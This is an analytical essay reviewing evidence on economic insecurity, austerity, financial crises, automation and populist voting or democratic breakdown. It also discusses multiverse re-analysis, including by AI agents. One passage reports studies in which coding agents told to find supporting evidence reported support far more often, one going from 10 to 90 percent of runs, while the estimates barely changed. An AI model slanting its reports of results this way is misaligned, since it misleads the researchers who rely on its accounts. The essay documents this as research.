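Some of that fall may have a cause other than publication bias. Suppose half of all voters live in places hit by a shock, and the shock raises the populist vote there from 20 to 22 percent. In data on individuals, the correlation between the shock and a populist vote is only about 0.025, because people vote as they do for many other reasons. In data on regions, where most individual differences average out, it could easily be 0.2. There are far fewer regions than voters, so regional studies would tend to combine large correlations with large standard errors even if nobody had hidden a result. Scheiring and colleagues also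 adjusted for each study's cause, region, discipline and method, but that would only partly solve this problem. Publication bias is still likely, given the unanimous results, but 0.016 is a rough estimate of the correlation that remains after correcting for it.

### The "one-third" claim

The most quoted figure from the review is that economic insecurity explains about one-third of recent surges in populism. This is a rule of thumb based on several studies with similar results, not an average of the 144 estimates.

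In an essay for the Illiberalism Studies Program, Scheiring lists some estimates of how much economic shocks contributed to far-right voting. Layoff notices to low-skilled workers accounted for 31 percent of the rise in the vote for the radical-right Sweden Democrats, and foreign-currency debt accounted for 35 percent of the rise in Hungary's far-right vote. In Western Europe, a one-standard-deviation increase in Chinese imports added 1.7 percentage points to the radical-right vote, which averaged 5 percent. Scheiring divides the first figure by the second and again gets about a third, but this ratio describes a gap between regions with different exposure to imports, not the share of the vote that imports caused.

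The correction is a good reason to think that one-third is too high, but it does not provide a better number. The corrected correlation is 28 percent of the original, but the blog post *Does economic hardship really explain populism?* rightly warns against cutting one-third by the same proportion, to about one-tenth. A partial correlation does not directly measure the size of an effect. It depends on how many votes a shock changes, but also on how much votes vary for other reasons and on whether the study compares people or regions.

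### Which kinds of insecurity matter

The results are more consistent for some causes than for others. The estimates are significantly positive in 28 of 47 cases for import competition, 24 of 42 for labour-market uncertainty, and 44 of 55 for all other causes combined. Scheiring and colleagues describe austerity, foreign-currency debt, housing shocks and subjective hardship as the most robust causes, and automation as more ambiguous. After correcting for publication bias, they still found that studies of those four causes were more likely to report a significant effect than studies of imports.

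The evidence is weakest for automation, import competition and labour-market uncertainty, the causes that most resemble displacement by AI. But a count of significant results measures how consistently an effect appears, not how large it is. Researchers have also studied imports far more than any other cause, so they have had more chances to find a subgroup or a country where the effect disappears. The housing result rests on only two estimates.

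Subjective hardship is hard to interpret because people who already dislike the government may describe the economy as worse than it is. Austerity is easier to interpret, but it differs from a job loss because a government chooses it. If austerity is the more reliable cause, the political effects of mass layoffs may depend heavily on whether governments respond by cutting or expanding benefits.

### How much of the populist vote is economic

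Margalit (2019) argues in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of populist support. He thinks other researchers confuse a cause's outcome significance, which is whether it changes who wins, with its explanatory significance, which is whether it accounts for much of the vote. He applies this distinction to Brexit in *Economic causes of populism*, a column based on the article. Globalisation may have moved enough votes to decide a referendum that Leave won by less than four points, but it explains little of why 52 percent of voters chose to leave.

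Economic insecurity likely helped cause the populist backlash. Scheiring and colleagues conclude that the evidence is enough to "conclusively disperse any doubts" about this, but their own tests for publication bias do not support that much confidence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one measures a shock's effect as a share of the rise in the populist vote and the other as a share of the total populist vote. Suppose the populist vote rises from 10 to 16 percent, and a shock caused 2 points of the increase. The shock explains a third of the rise but only an eighth of the populist vote. The share of the rise is more useful for a forecast about AI, because the question is how much job losses from AI would add to populists' existing support.

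This does not resolve every difference. Scheiring writes in his essay that Chinese imports explained around one-third of the Leave vote, which would be about 17 points. Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism*, in which Margalit restates his case, puts the effect at about 4 points. Even if imports explain a third of something else, such as the differences between regions, calling this a third of the Leave vote is misleading.

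Margalit also cites a study of 25 countries in which economic insecurity accounted for about 7.4 percent of the populist vote, including indirect effects. In his own analysis of ten European countries, economically insecure people usually made up 15 to 35 percent of a country's right-wing populist voters. He treats such shares as an upper limit on what insecurity can explain. Scheiring responds that a factory closure affects a whole neighbourhood, including people who keep their jobs. If he is right, the limit is too low, because some financially secure voters are reacting to losses around them.

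They also disagree about culture. Scheiring points to studies in which economic shocks increased hostility to immigrants as evidence that insecurity causes part of the cultural backlash. Margalit replies that people who dislike social change can become more dissatisfied with the economy as a result. Both could be true, but Margalit's point is a particular problem for studies that measure insecurity by asking people how insecure they feel.

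### Different analysts, different answers

Corrections for publication bias address missing results, but they do not show how analysing the same data differently would have changed the published results.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the analytical choices that Breznau and colleagues recorded for each team explained very little of the variation.

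Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose between measures of immigration and between six areas of policy, such as health care and pensions, and immigration might affect support for each differently. That is a fair explanation for some of the spread. But Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they meant to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a general hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Research on insecurity and populism fits that description well.

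In a random sample of 20 of the teams, 22 percent of the estimates were significantly negative, 19 percent were significantly positive and the rest were insignificant. An editor could have made the literature look unanimous in either direction by publishing only the negative or only the positive results.

In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) tested every combination of a long list of analytical choices. For welfare spending alone, they combined 262,143 sets of control variables with 1,512 versions of the sample, period, outcome measure, fixed effects and standard errors. Across four topics, this produced about 3.6 billion estimates. Most of the supposed causes of welfare spending were significant in only 20 to 40 percent of the estimates, and almost all switched sign. Results on democratisation were similarly unstable,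 while those on trust in institutions held up better. The choice of sample and outcome measure affected the results more than the choice of controls.

Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist at LMU Munich, objected that many of these models were unjustified and made the uncertainty look far greater than it is (LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025)). She is right that a bad model, such as one that controls for something the shock itself changed, is no evidence against a good one. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas answer that scholars disagree about which models are justified, and that more than 65 percent of the estimates were insignificant even in her restricted set. But an insignificant estimate may be imprecise yet stable across models. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, add that the most common result across many specifications is not more likely to be correct,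 so researchers learn more by finding which modeling choices change the answer than by counting significant results.

### Re-running papers with AI agents

Until recently, checking a whole literature this way took too much work, but AI agents have made it much easier. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents rebuild the data for 324 finance and accounting papers and re-estimate each paper's main claim, using 62,409 specifications in total. For the average claim of a positive or negative effect, 68 percent of the specifications kept the published sign, but only 25 percent also had a p-value below 0.10.

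The agents reproduced 42 percent of these claims using the papers' own specifications. The other 58 percent are not necessarily wrong, because Gao and Xiao found the original data or code for only 20 papers, and the agents succeeded far more often when they had them. Among the claims the agents did reproduce, 64 percent of specifications still supported the claim after one choice was changed, and 47 percent did after three or more were changed.

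Each of these papers reused one of 13 natural experiments to study new outcomes, much as researchers have used the growth of Chinese imports to study first jobs and then votes. Claims about a shock's direct effects were more robust than claims about its indirect effects, but this comparison relies on only eight papers (p = 0.063). If the same holds for trade, the estimated effect on jobs should be more reliable than the estimated effect on elections.

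Using AI agents does not by itself make results look fragile. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a similar exercise on medical papers, most of which held up well under alternative analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao had the replication files for ten papers from a management journal, and the agents reproduced all the original estimates. Under alternative specifications, these estimates also mostly kept their signs, but they often lost statistical significance.

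AI agents can also make selective reporting easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, including American election surveys. Depending on the dataset, agents told to look for evidence confirming a hypothesis supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two coding agents the immigration data from the 73-team study. When they told one agent, Claude Code, to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it reported support rose from 10 to 90 percent, although the estimates barely changed. Anyone who uses agents to re-test the populism studies should therefore decide in advance which specifications to run and what would count as support.

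## Financial crises, austerity and the breakdown of democracies

In the review by Scheiring and colleagues, austerity and foreign-currency debt were among the causes of populism with the most consistent results. Both often follow a financial crisis, in which banks fail or need rescuing. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) traced politics in 20 rich countries after such crises, using 827 elections between 1870 and 2014. They could classify far-right parties only from 1919.

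The far right won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. The far left made no significant gain. To separate the effect of the financial crisis from that of the slump, Funke and colleagues also looked at ordinary recessions and at slumps at least as deep but without a financial crisis. The table shows how much the far-right vote had grown five years after each kind of downturn began, roughly in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

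| Period | Recession with a financial crisis | Ordinary recession | Deep slump without a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–2014 | 33 (9) | 8 (4) | 12 (12) |
| 1919–1938 | 38 (10) | 22 (4) | 26 (7) |
| 1950–2014 | 36 (7) | 9 (5) | 29 (25) |

These percentages are relative to the far right's existing vote share, so a party with 6 percent of the vote that grows by a third reaches 8 percent. The raw averages rise by more, probably because they give full weight to the very large swings in Germany and Italy between the wars.

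The contrast with ordinary recessions is convincing for the period since 1950. Between the wars, the far right also gained after ordinary recessions, and the difference between those gains and the gains after financial crises isn't statistically significant. Funke and colleagues say that deep slumps without a financial crisis did not have similar effects, but their figures support this only for the first few years. By the fifth year after a postwar slump, the estimate is 36 for slumps with a financial crisis and 29 for deep slumps without one. The second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or larger than that of a financial crisis. Mass layoffs that left the banks intact would belong to this second category, for which the evidence is weakest.

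The effects also fade. The far right's gains were no longer statistically significant after the eighth year, and most of the other political measures had returned to their old levels by the tenth. Strikes, riots and demonstrations rose after a crisis from about 1.2 to almost 3 incidents per country per year. Since 1950, however, only demonstrations have clearly increased after crises. The evidence for general strikes is weaker, and riots have not increased.

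Funke and colleagues suggest that voters excuse a recession caused by an oil shock or a war but blame politicians for a financial crash, and that voters resent paying to rescue banks. The researchers did not test these explanations. If the political effects of a shock depend mainly on blame, its size will predict them poorly.

### Spending cuts and unrest

Governments often respond to a crisis by cutting spending, which makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to the crisis or to the cuts. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, compared the two in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported in each country and year. Years of rising spending averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents, years with cuts of more than 3 percent of GDP averaged 2.7,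 and years with cuts of 5 percent or more averaged about 4.

With growth held constant, a spending cut of 2.5 percent of GDP was associated with 0.16 more incidents of unrest per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72. On these estimates, cutting spending by one percent of GDP adds about as much unrest as losing three percentage points of growth. Tax rises had almost no effect. Most of the extra incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes, not assassinations or attempts to seize power.

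The same trouble could still cause both the cuts and the unrest. Ponticelli and Voth therefore used cuts in nearby countries the year before as an instrument, reasoning that governments learn from their neighbours. This raised the estimate from 0.16 to 1.7 incidents, more than twice the average level of unrest. They argue that politicians avoid cuts when they expect unrest, which would make the simple comparison's estimate too low. That probably happens, but a tenfold gap is a lot for it to explain. Neighbours also share export markets and lenders, and controlling for the neighbours' growth may not fully remove the influence of those ties. The instrument is also only moderately strong (F = 9.6). For these reasons, the direction of the effect is more believable than the larger estimate.

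They found the link only in democracies and not in more autocratic countries, where protest is more dangerous. More protest after a budget cut can therefore be a sign that people are free to object. Such protest counts as political instability in the broad sense, but it does not show that democracy is failing.

### Benefit cuts and Brexit

Britain offers a way to follow the effects of austerity on individual voters. From 2010, a Conservative-led government cut welfare benefits, and by 2015 spending on them had fallen by 23 percent per person in real terms. The cuts ranged from 6 percent in some districts to 46 percent in others, and the poorest districts lost most. (One of the first critics to write to Thiemo Fetzer about his research on these cuts said there had been no austerity at all and asked him to retract the paper, as he recounts in *Debunking myths on links between austerity and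 Brexit* (2019).)

*Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2019) found that support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, grew by an estimated 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the harder-hit districts once the cuts took effect. Fetzer also followed individuals in a survey of 40,000 households. People who lost benefits, such as social housing tenants judged to have a spare bedroom, became more likely to support UKIP and to say that public officials did not care about them. This is better evidence than a comparison of districts alone, because it shows the same people changing their views after a cut that affected them.

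It is less certain that austerity caused Brexit. Places with more UKIP voters also voted more strongly for Leave, and Fetzer uses that link to estimate that Leave would have received at least 6 points less without austerity. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so even a third of that effect would have been enough to change the result. But the link between UKIP and Leave across districts may not hold for the voters whom austerity moved, and the estimate again assumes that people who lost nothing did not react.

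Areas with many low-skilled workers did not turn to UKIP in the decade before 2010, although wages there were already falling behind. Fetzer argues that benefits had made up for some of the loss, and that the backlash began when the government withdrew them. This agrees with the Indian evidence on job guarantees and rebellion, though a vote for UKIP is a far milder outcome than rebellion.

### Debt and the far right in Hungary

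In Hungary the shock raised people's debts rather than lowering their incomes. By 2008, about two thirds of household debt was in foreign currency, nearly all of it in Swiss francs, because interest rates on franc loans were lower. The forint then fell 23 percent against the franc by the election of April 2010, which increased the repayments in forints. The far right's share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 2006 to 17 percent in 2010, when almost all of it went to the Jobbik party.

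*Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism* (Gyöngyösi and Verner, 2020) compares postcodes that had many franc loans with postcodes that had few. Whether a household's loan was in francs or forints depended largely on when it borrowed, because the government subsidised forint mortgages until 2004 and then cut the subsidy back. Voting trends in the two groups of postcodes were similar before the crisis. Afterwards, an unexpected rise in debt worth 10 percent of income added between 1.6 and 3.0 percentage points to the far-right vote share. Franc loans account for about 3 points of the far right's rise, or a fifth of it, well below the 35 percent that Scheiring gives for Hungary.

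Hardship alone does not explain who changed their vote. Jobbik gained where more people defaulted on franc loans, but defaults on forint loans made no difference. Jobbik had promised relief to people with franc loans, while other parties were vague or ignored them. Places with more franc loans did not vote more strongly against migrant quotas in a 2016 referendum, which suggests that debt had not simply made people more xenophobic. Many of these voters seem to have supported the party that offered to help them, and a mainstream party could have made the same offer.

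Gyöngyösi and Verner also suggest how the debt crisis may have led to democratic backsliding. Jobbik never governed, but its success pulled Fidesz, the larger right-wing party, towards populism, and Fidesz went on to weaken Hungary's democratic institutions. This part of their account is based on history, and they did not measure the effect. Fidesz had already won just over half of the vote in 2010, which Hungary's electoral system turned into two thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. Fidesz might well have used this power in the same way if Jobbik had never existed.

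### Germany, 1930 to 1933

People who fear that mass unemployment will destroy democracy usually have interwar Germany in mind. Industrial output fell by 40 percent, and a third of the workforce was unemployed by 1933. The Nazi Party won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928, 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932.

In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues studied the collapse of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, in July 1931. Incomes fell by about 8 percentage points more in towns that depended on Danatbank than in others. These towns had not supported the Nazis more than other towns before the collapse, but their Nazi vote share grew by up to 2.9 percentage points more between the elections of 1930 and July 1932. This is about 15 percent of the average gain, so most of the swing would have occurred without the bank's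 collapse.

The failure of a second large bank, Dresdner Bank, did similar economic damage but did not produce the same surge in Nazi votes. Newspapers had blamed the crisis on Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and the Nazis presented this as proof that Jews controlled finance. In towns that had persecuted Jews in the Middle Ages or voted for anti-Jewish parties before 1914, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain. The political effect of a bank's failure therefore depended on whom people could be persuaded to blame.

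Austerity also contributed to the Nazis' rise. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was a quarter to half a standard deviation higher. The result held when they compared neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets.

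Neither study can explain the whole rise, because almost half of it had happened by the September 1930 election, when Danatbank was still open and Brüning's first austerity plan was two months old. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues regard that election as a verdict on austerity. Voters may have been reacting to the plan's announcement, but they could hardly have been reacting to its effects so soon.

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) used local election results to estimate how different groups voted. It found that the Nazis did best among people whom the slump had hurt but who were unlikely to become unemployed, such as shopkeepers, self-employed professionals and people who worked in a family business. The unemployed turned disproportionately to the Communists. These estimates are uncertain because they are inferred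 from local totals, not from records of individual votes. But if they are roughly right, a count of lost jobs could miss the voters who matter most.

The end of German democracy also depended on more than votes. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Brüning's successor eased austerity in the second half of 1932, the economy showed signs of recovery, and the Nazi vote fell to 33.1 percent in November. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933. The slump had made the Nazis the largest party, but Hindenburg and the politicians around him chose to bring them into government when they could have kept them out.

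### Why other democracies survived the Depression

The United States had a slump about as severe as Germany's and very high unemployment, but remained a democracy. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, compared elections across countries and found that the far right gained more where the economy had done badly over several years, not just in the year of the vote. The effect was greatest in countries that had little experience of democracy, had lost the First World War, or had electoral systems that let small parties into parliament easily, all of which were true of Germany.

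Whether a regime survived depended even more on its past. According to *Democratic Legacies, the Associational Landscape, and Democratic Survival*, every old democracy in north-western Europe and the former British settler colonies survived the interwar period. Countries with more clubs, unions and other civic associations were also less likely to lose their democracy. *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (2017) concludes that even the Great Depression did little to undermine established democracies, and that only new and fragile ones broke down.

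This pattern is encouraging for today's rich democracies, but it comes from a few dozen countries, and the old democracies had other advantages. Most were richer and almost none had lost the First World War, so no one can say with much confidence which advantage protected them. Researchers also disagree about whether the Depression caused the breakdowns at all. Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning (2015) note in *Economic crisis and democratic breakdown in the interwar years* that most comparative studies of the period found no independent effect of economic crisis, a finding they set out to reassess. Several democracies, including Italy's and Poland's, had already fallen before 1929.

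### Rich democracies rarely fall

Evidence from after the Second World War supports the same conclusion. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Democracies spent a combined 736 years with income per head above $6,055 in 1985 prices, Argentina's level in 1975, and none fell while above that level. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell.

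The risk could be above zero even though no breakdown occurred in these 736 years. If it were 0.4 percent a year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no breakdowns. The data therefore rule out a risk much above 4 percent per decade, if the years are independent and the future resembles the Cold War. Neither assumption is safe, since most of the years come from the same few countries and a shock could hit all of them at once.

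Daniel Treisman found in *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) that breakdown becomes much less likely as democracies grow richer and older, and that the historical record implies a very low risk for a country like the United States. This base rate is the right starting point for a forecast, but it would be too low if AI weakened whatever makes rich democracies stable, such as governments' dependence on their citizens' work.

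### When bad times bring democracy

Economic shocks can also bring down dictators. Brückner and Ciccone found that bad rainfall led to democratization in Africa, though this is disputed. *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (2010), a larger study by Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh, used rainfall, temperature and commodity prices as instruments for growth in 154 countries from 1950 to 2007. Slower growth made a move towards democracy more likely in the short run, and contractions caused by bad weather seemed to matter most. The exclusion restriction is as doubtful in both studies as it was in the dispute over rainfall and civil war.

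The theory behind them is nevertheless sensible. People give up less income by protesting during a slump, and rulers may give them the vote to prevent a revolution. Ponticelli and Voth mention research that explains the spread of voting rights in Western countries this way. Indonesia is a more recent example. Its currency collapsed in the Asian financial crisis, riots followed, and President Suharto resigned in May 1998 after three decades in power. The country held free elections the next year.

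In democracies and dictatorships alike, a shock mainly hurts whoever is in office. Indonesians could not vote Suharto out, so the crisis brought down the regime along with him. Voters in a democracy can replace the government and keep the system, which may be why established democracies survive slumps that topple dictatorships. A forecaster who combines both kinds of country in one measure of "instability" will mix democratic gains with democratic losses, and could find no average effect even if shocks had large effects in each.

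### Recent backsliding

Since the Cold War, elected leaders have more often eroded democracies gradually than abolished them. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, found that income inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where and when this erosion happens. They found that even rich and old democracies are at risk if they are very unequal. This need not contradict Treisman, because a country can be at risk of erosion while complete breakdown remains unlikely.

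Inequality changes slowly rather than as a shock, so the study does not show that sudden job losses lead to backsliding. Unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, such as their parties and ethnic divisions. Still, if the association is causal, AI's effect on the distribution of income over a decade could matter more for democracy than how suddenly the first layoffs come.

Researchers also disagree about how much backsliding there has been. Most measure it with expert ratings of matters such as the independence of a country's courts. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, instead used indicators that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggest that the attention to backsliding may have made experts more pessimistic, although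 they do not deny that some countries have declined.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, the largest of the expert-coded datasets, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They found little evidence that their experts had grown more pessimistic, and argued that the supposedly objective indicators miss much of what backsliding involves. The second argument is strong, because a leader who controls the press and the courts can still lose an election, and counting defeats would then make the democracy look healthy. But Little and Meng are right that the global trend is too uncertain to serve as evidence that economic change is destroying democracy. Whether a rich democracy has ever fallen also depends partly on expert judgement, because V-Dem stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in 2020, when it was far richer than Argentina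 had been in 1975.

The table lists ten well-known cases in which scholars have accused an elected leader of weakening democracy, to give a rough count of how often an economic shock came first. A shock here means a recession, a financial crisis or a collapse in the price of the country's main export in the three years before the leader won power.

| Country and year | Economy in the previous three years | Shock? |
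|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1998 | Collapse in the oil price | Yes |
| Russia, 2000 | Default and currency crisis | Yes |
| Turkey, 2002 | Banking crisis | Yes |
| Hungary, 2010 | Financial crisis and recession | Yes |
| India, 2014 | Growth, though slower than before | No |
| Poland, 2015 | Steady growth | No |
| Philippines, 2016 | Rapid growth | No |
| United States, 2016 | Growth since 2009 | No |
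| Brazil, 2018 | Deep recession | Yes |
| El Salvador, 2019 | Slow but steady growth | No |

Five of the ten cases followed a shock, but the count depends on the rule used. An eight-year window would add the United States. Turkey would drop out if the erosion itself had to begin soon after the shock, because most of it came about a decade later. The ten are also famous cases, not a random sample.

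More importantly, it leaves out the shocks that did not lead to backsliding. Spain, Portugal and Ireland had some of the worst slumps in Europe after 2008, with unemployment in Spain passing 25 percent, but all three remained democracies. To know whether shocks raise the risk of backsliding, one would have to compare all the elections that followed a shock with all those that did not. Backsliding can also happen without a shock. Poland's economy had grown every year for more than two decades when its voters elected the government that went on to take control of the constitutional court.

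## Machine-breaking, industrial robots and the radical right

The clearest evidence that labour-saving machines can lead to violence comes from the English countryside. Between 1830 and 1832, farm workers and craftsmen carried out more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on local authorities, in the name of a mythical leader called Captain Swing. One of their main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from husks. Farm labourers had earned up to half their winter income by threshing by hand, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five.

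*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares records of threshing machines with riots in 9,674 parishes. The records come from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had fewer riots and about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil had no significant relation to unrest before 1830, which supports the method, although recorded unrest was so rare in those years that the test could have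 missed a link. A poor harvest also contributed to the riots. If it hurt the wheat districts most, the method would overstate the machines' effect.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. In a simple comparison, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 extra riots, but the instrumental-variable estimates are 6.4 to 6.6. The larger estimates can't be literally correct, because multiplying them by the average number of recorded machines per parish gives 0.4 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31. The simple comparison implies that machines caused only about 7 percent of the riots. This is probably too low, because the newspapers missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 11 percent had advertised one. The lower end of the instrumental-variable confidence interval implies that machines caused a little under two thirds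 of the riots, which is at least possible.

The effect also depended on whether workers had other ways to make a living. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the instrument is too weak to use within the smaller groups. In a feature by the American Economic Association, Voth says the riots needed the right underlying conditions as well as a trigger.

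Unemployment figures would have been little help in predicting the riots. In 1834, winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher in places where the machines had spread, although the gap may have been wider before rioters destroyed hundreds of the machines.

The state had already crushed an earlier wave of machine-breaking by the Luddites, textile workers who feared for their jobs. Between 1811 and 1813 the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington first took to fight Napoleon's army in the Peninsular War, according to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018). Parliament also made breaking textile machines punishable by death. The army put down the 1830 riots too, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned were not executed.

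Frey and colleagues write that the Luddites achieved nothing except a larger army deployment. The Swing rioters may have achieved more. The abstract of the 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that areas that rioted lagged for decades in adopting new technology and in patents, but the published article omits this claim. Caprettini and Voth also cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more property owners the vote. If that is right, the riots helped make Britain slightly more democratic, although the labourers still could not vote.

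### Robots and the 2016 American election

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, assemble or pack goods without a human operator. Frey and colleagues used a shift-share design to estimate how much the use of robots grew in each American commuting zone between 2011 and 2015. They compared this growth with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidency.

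The Republican share rose 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. With controls for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and the state, the difference falls to about 0.4 points. When Frey and colleagues predict exposure from each area's industries in 1980, the difference is about 0.9 points.

That last estimate has a t-value of 3.4 and would probably remain significant after a correction for shared industries as large as the one Adão and colleagues found for Chinese imports. But there are only 19 industries, and car makers use far more robots than most others, so a change in the American car industry that affected both investment and votes could bias the result. Frey and colleagues tried an instrument based on robot adoption in Europe, which would help with this problem, but with all the controls it predicts almost nothing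 (F = 1.0). And because they compare only two elections, they cannot rule out that the exposed counties were already moving towards the Republicans before 2012.

They then calculated how the election would have gone if exposure to robots had grown less. The table shows the Republican lead as a percentage of the vote.

| | Actual result | 10% less growth | 75% less growth | 95% less growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
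| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Hillary Clinton wins only in the last column, and that win depends on taking Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation uses an estimate of 1.31 points for each extra robot per thousand workers. Trump would keep Pennsylvania and the presidency if the true effect were below about 1.29, which is well within the 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.1. With the estimate of 0.55 from the ordinary regression, only Michigan would change hands.

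The exercise also relies on the same restrictive assumptions as the one about Chinese imports, so the claim that robots elected Trump is much less well supported than the claim that they moved some votes towards him.

### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

The European evidence concerns radical-right parties, which are nationalist, oppose immigration and criticise established institutions. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 14 West European countries between 1993 and 2016. To avoid mistaking local economic conditions for the effect of robots, it predicted robot adoption in each country from adoption in the same industries elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation rise in a region's exposure to robots added 1.8 percentage points to the radical-right vote share, which averaged 5.7 percent.

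That estimate has a t-value of 2.2, so correcting for shared industries could easily make it statistically insignificant. Regional averages also combine people who gained from robots with people who lost, so Anelli and colleagues put more weight on evidence from individual voters.

A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because a man who would once have built cars may now be a cleaner. Anelli and colleagues instead used data on who held which jobs in the early 1990s. From a voter's age, sex, education and region, they estimated the chance that the voter would have worked in an occupation that machines can take over. They then multiplied that chance by the growth of robots in the voter's country to measure exposure.

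The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), covers 13 countries from 1999 to 2015. It found that exposure to robot adoption raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points, against a baseline of 4.8 percent, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*. The effect on support for the radical left was a third as large. In the 2019 version, the estimate for the radical right fell from 2.8 to 1.3 points when workers' perceptions, rather than experts' ratings, determined which occupations counted as at risk.

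Less educated men score high on this measure of exposure, and they may support the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The main regressions in the 2019 version do not hold education constant, because education is part of the measure. Controlling for social class and values, such as attitudes to tradition and gay rights, reduced the estimates by about a quarter, so values seem unlikely to explain the whole result. But anything else that led less educated voters across Europe to support the radical right would still look like an effect of robots.

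Even if the estimate is right, robots probably explain little of the radical right's gains since then. According to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* (2025), Alternative for Germany rose from 10.4 percent of the vote in 2021 to 20.8 percent in 2025, and Austria's Freedom Party from 16.2 percent in 2019 to 28.9 percent in 2024. Robots spread too gradually to account for such large jumps within a few years.

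Voters may not connect their troubles with machines. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. In a review of the research, Gallego and Kurer (2022) suggest that people may blame other causes for what technology does to their jobs. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the reason for the layoffs was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Some people do blame machines, though. In a 2014 survey of Americans without jobs, 35 percent said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they were not working, and 32 percent mentioned jobs going overseas.

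### Fear of decline and actual job loss

Robots seem to have changed the votes of more people than they put out of work. The estimate of 1.31 points means one extra robot per thousand workers moved about 13 votes in every thousand. Anelli and colleagues cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which found that one extra robot reduced employment in an American commuting zone by about six jobs. Unless the voting estimate is far too high, many of the people who switched their votes had not lost a job to a robot.

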